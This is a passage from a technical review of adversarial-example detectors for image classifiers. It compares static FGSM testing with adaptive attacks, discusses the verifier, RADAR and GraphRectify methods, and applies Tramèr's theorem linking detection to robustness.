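A detector's detection rate can be close to 100% on FGSM images and close to zero on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector. Training on matched pairs of clean and FGSM images doesn't help, because the pairs are filtered only by whether the FGSM image fools the classifier, not by whether the detector would miss some other image nearby. Tramèr notes that detectors of this kind repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks from 2017 on.

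A developer can train the detector on adaptive attacks, as Metzen's group did when it retrained its CIFAR-10 detector in 2017. The developer has to keep making new examples during training, because those that are hard for the detector to catch at the start may be easy later.

### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step it receives clean images and newly altered versions of them, made to fool the classifier and to be difficult for the current verifier. No pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

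The verifier doesn't learn the labels "clean" and "adversarial". It learns to give each altered image x̃ the label of its original, y, by minimising

$$\ell(g(x), y) + 1.5\,\ell(g(\tilde x), y) + 0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,g(x)\big)$$

where g is the verifier and ℓ is a slightly softened cross-entropy loss. The first two terms reward correct labels on clean and altered images. The third is a distance between the two networks' scores on clean images, which keeps the verifier from drifting away from the classifier where no attack is present.

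When the system is in use, the classifier predicts a class, and the detection score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to that class. If the classifier labels a picture "ship" and the verifier assigns "ship" a probability of 0.92, the score is 0.08. If an attack makes the classifier label a frog "ship" and the verifier assigns "ship" only 0.15, the score is 0.85.

The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and it is less accurate than the original. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier got 93.4% right and the verifier 85.7%. This gap of 7.7 percentage points is close to the average drop of 7.6 points that Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* when comparing adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The verifier never chooses the label, so its mistakes lead to refusals instead of wrong answers.

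### Thresholds and test data

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a separate threshold for each predicted class. They set aside 15% of the training images for calibration, group them by predicted class, and put each threshold at the 95th percentile of the group's scores, so about 5% of the clean images in each group score above it. With a single threshold, a class that is difficult for the verifier, such as cats, might have many more false alarms than an easy one. If a group has fewer than 20 images, the system uses a threshold calculated from all the calibration images.

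For CIFAR-10 this leaves roughly 750 calibration images per class. They include images that the classifier gets wrong, as real inputs would. The measured false-positive rate on test images was 5.55%.

The rules for adversarial test images are stricter. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack only test images that the classifier labels correctly, and each attack targets a wrong class chosen in advance. They keep 1,000 successful examples per test, 100 for each of the ten target classes, and check that each one stays within the permitted perturbation size.

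The 2,000 clean images are balanced by class too, so the equal numbers make the predicted class almost useless for telling whether an image was attacked. Filtering also changes the mix of images less here than with FGSM at a small ε, because at least 96.4% of the attacks succeeded. However, this is not a matched-pair test, because the clean images aren't the originals of the attacked ones and include the 6.6% that the classifier gets wrong.

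### What the verifier catches

All the attacks in the test took the verifier into account. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the L∞ attacks limited to 8/255 and the L2 attack to a norm of 3.0:

| Images | Attack | ROC-AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Missed at the class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner style, L2 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
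| SVHN | PGD, L∞ | 80.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini and Wagner style, L2 | 71.5% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ | 79.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | Carlini and Wagner style, L2 | 87.9% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the verifier's ROC-AUC was 79.1% and 79.2% against two L∞ attacks it had not been trained on, almost the same as against PGD. This is encouraging, but both attacks use gradients and have the same ε as the training attack, so they are not very different from it.

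The verifier still misses more than half of the L∞ attacks. An attacker who accepts any wrong class, rather than one chosen in advance, could probably do better.

The L2 result on CIFAR-10 is worse than its ROC-AUC suggests. The verifier caught 2.7% of the attacks, while flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught 5%. Most of the attacked images must score higher than a typical clean image but lower than the few clean images that set the threshold.

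The size of the perturbations may explain why STL-10 is different. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, so a test norm of 3.0 is well above anything the verifier trained on. A full-size STL-10 image, at 96 by 96 pixels, has nine times as many values, and the same change gives a norm of 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the full size, as seems likely from the longer running time, the L2 attack on STL-10 was within the range of perturbation sizes used in training.

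They also tested four simpler detectors, each against attacks that took it into account. On CIFAR-10, all four had a ROC-AUC of about 3% or less and missed at least 98% of the attacks. One of them, a version of the Mahalanobis detector, scored 0.55%. Reversing the scores would have made dropout uncertainty a useful detector on static BIM images, but it fails here because an attacker who knew about the reversal would adapt to it.

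### Which part of the training matters

Removing adaptive training reduced the verifier's ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of missed attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. This makes sense because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and, without difficult examples to learn from, tends to agree with the classifier even when an attack has fooled the classifier.

The method's other main component did not improve detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far identify an "activation signature" for each class, a set of up to 256 internal measurements that best separate genuine members of the class from images altered to look like members. They use the signatures to make the training examples resemble the target class inside the classifier. Without the signatures, the ROC-AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the share of attacks the verifier missed fell from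 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures did improve accuracy on clean images, but a developer who cares most about catching attacks would do better without them.

### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) compare static and adaptive training data more directly in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their method, RADAR, also leaves the classifier unchanged, but its detector is a separate network that labels images clean or adversarial. They first trained detectors on static PGD images at ε = 16/255, then trained them further on adaptive examples. Each batch contained equal numbers of clean and altered images, and every altered image was labelled adversarial even if the attack had failed.

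The table gives the average ROC-AUC of six detectors, in percent. The ImageNet tests used only 50 classes because adaptive training was so expensive.

| Images | Static PGD, before | Adaptive attack, before | Static PGD, after | Adaptive attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 13 | 99 | 98 |
| SVHN | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0 | 98 | 99 |

The first two columns describe the same detectors. A developer who ran only the static test would have seen perfect scores on all three datasets. These detectors were trained on PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM, so replacing FGSM with PGD in the training set doesn't solve the problem.

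At the 5% false-positive rate that Lapid and colleagues use, their system refuses one clean image in twenty. They write that their method involves no trade-off between accuracy on clean and attacked images because the classifier stays the same, but that is true only of the classifier.

The scores after retraining are much higher than the verifier's, but they may not measure the worst case. The adaptive tests use only the attack from the retraining and one close relative. The detectors also generally did better as ε increased. A larger ε never weakens the best attack, so the tests cannot have found the best attack at every ε. Attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time at some settings but at most 6% of the time at 16/255, the largest perturbation in the main tests, so the tests must have missed at least some successful attacks at 16/255.

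### GraphRectify

*GraphRectify*, also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adapts a detector when its owner replaces the classifier. A detector that reads a classifier's internal activations usually stops working with a new classifier, and reusing one unchanged gave a ROC-AUC of only 29.9%. The method keeps the part of the detector that compares activations from different layers and trains a small adapter for the new classifier. Averaged over three datasets and three classifier replacements, this gave 87.7% against adaptive attacks, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch did better, with 78.9% compared to 76.4%.

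The training data are PGD images at ε = 8/255, including those from failed attacks, each paired with its original. FGSM appears only in the final tests, as one of four attacks that take the detector into account. It produced the lowest ROC-AUC, 83.6%, followed by 87.4% for 20-step PGD, 88.5% for an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, and 91.2% for a longer iterative attack.

The single-step attack was the hardest to detect, which is odd because the iterative attacks could in principle reach the same images. Failed attacks may account for part of the difference. The classifier still got 9.0% of the attacked images right on average, and if all of those came from FGSM, they would be 36% of the FGSM images. The iterative attacks may also have been weaker than they should have been.

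The second explanation would also help reconcile the result with the other two studies. This detector trained only on attacks against the classifier, as RADAR's did before retraining, yet it kept a ROC-AUC of 87.7%, while the ROC-AUC of the detectors in those studies fell close to zero. The paper recommends testing against stronger adaptive attacks. Its detector had an accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold, which makes it less useful there than the ROC-AUC suggests.

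### Tramèr's check on detection claims

By Tramèr's theorem, a detector robust at ε can be turned into a slow classifier robust at ε/2, so one can check these results without running an attack. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A similar argument works in reverse. It starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and builds a system that rejects any input within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. If an attacked image lies at most ε from its original, some image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is robust within ε/2 of the original. If it labels the attacked image wrongly, the two labels differ and the system rejects the attacked image. The system also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy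 falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Both proofs require a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The L∞ and L2 norms satisfy it, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, does not.

The main limitation is still computing time, since a slow classifier might be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr doubts this, partly because the extra computation is available only when the classifier is in use, not during training, and nobody knows how to gain much robustness from extra computation at that stage.

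To apply the theorem to published results, Tramèr adds up the three ways a system can go wrong:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{false-positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{classifier's error on clean images}$$

For the verifier on CIFAR-10, this is 5.55% + 57.2% + 7.0%, or about 70%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 30% if the tested attacks are close to the worst case. RADAR's averages give 5% + 2% + 6.7%, leaving about 86%. The table compares these with five detectors from earlier sections, using Tramèr's figures for those five:

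| Detector | Images | ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class (Grosse) | MNIST | 0.5, L∞ | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2, L2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, L2 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255, L∞ | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0, L2 | 67% | 54% |
| RADAR | CIFAR-10 | 16/255, L∞ | 86% | 75% |
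| Signature-guided verifier | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, L∞ | 30% | 79% |

The 75% figure is the accuracy under attack of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 survey. The other classifier figures date from 2021, so the small gap for density and uncertainty may have since closed.

RADAR's result would imply a classifier 11 points more robust than the best in that survey and close to human performance. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that people label only about 90% of such attacked images correctly, because the perturbation sometimes changes what the picture appears to show. They calculated that reaching this level with existing training methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. RADAR's detectors trained on adaptive examples for only 20 epochs, so an undiscovered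 weakness is a more likely explanation for the result than a breakthrough of that size.

The verifier's result is believable by this test. By the reverse theorem, a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255 would give a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, so there may be room for improvement.

A defence can partly avoid the theorem's limits if it keeps learning after deployment. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a defence that learns from the unlabelled test images, including attacked ones, before deciding which to reject. Guided by Tramèr's construction, they reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The approach needs the test images in advance, or at least in batches, which many services could not provide.

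### Uses for FGSM data

Adaptive examples take far more computation to generate than FGSM images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each step of a classifier's training take nine times as much computation as usual. Over 20 epochs, RADAR used 2,000 attack steps per image (100 per epoch), and the verifier used 140 (seven per epoch). An FGSM dataset takes one step per image, and the developer can reuse it for every detector.

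That makes FGSM suitable for early development, when a developer can use it to find bugs, compare possible measurements and discard detectors that fail even a simple test. It could also supply examples for the static stage of training, before the adaptive stage. RADAR used PGD for the static stage, and none of these studies tried FGSM there.

FGSM is also useful for checking tests that use stronger attacks. If a single-step attack evades a detector more often than an iterative attack with the same ε and goal, developers should check the iterative test before relying on its result. The comparison should count only images that fool the classifier.

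A static FGSM score can also reflect a real threat if the attackers don't know that a detector exists and use standard tools against the classifier. The operator then has to keep the detector secret, and the score doesn't measure how well the detector would work if attackers found out about it.
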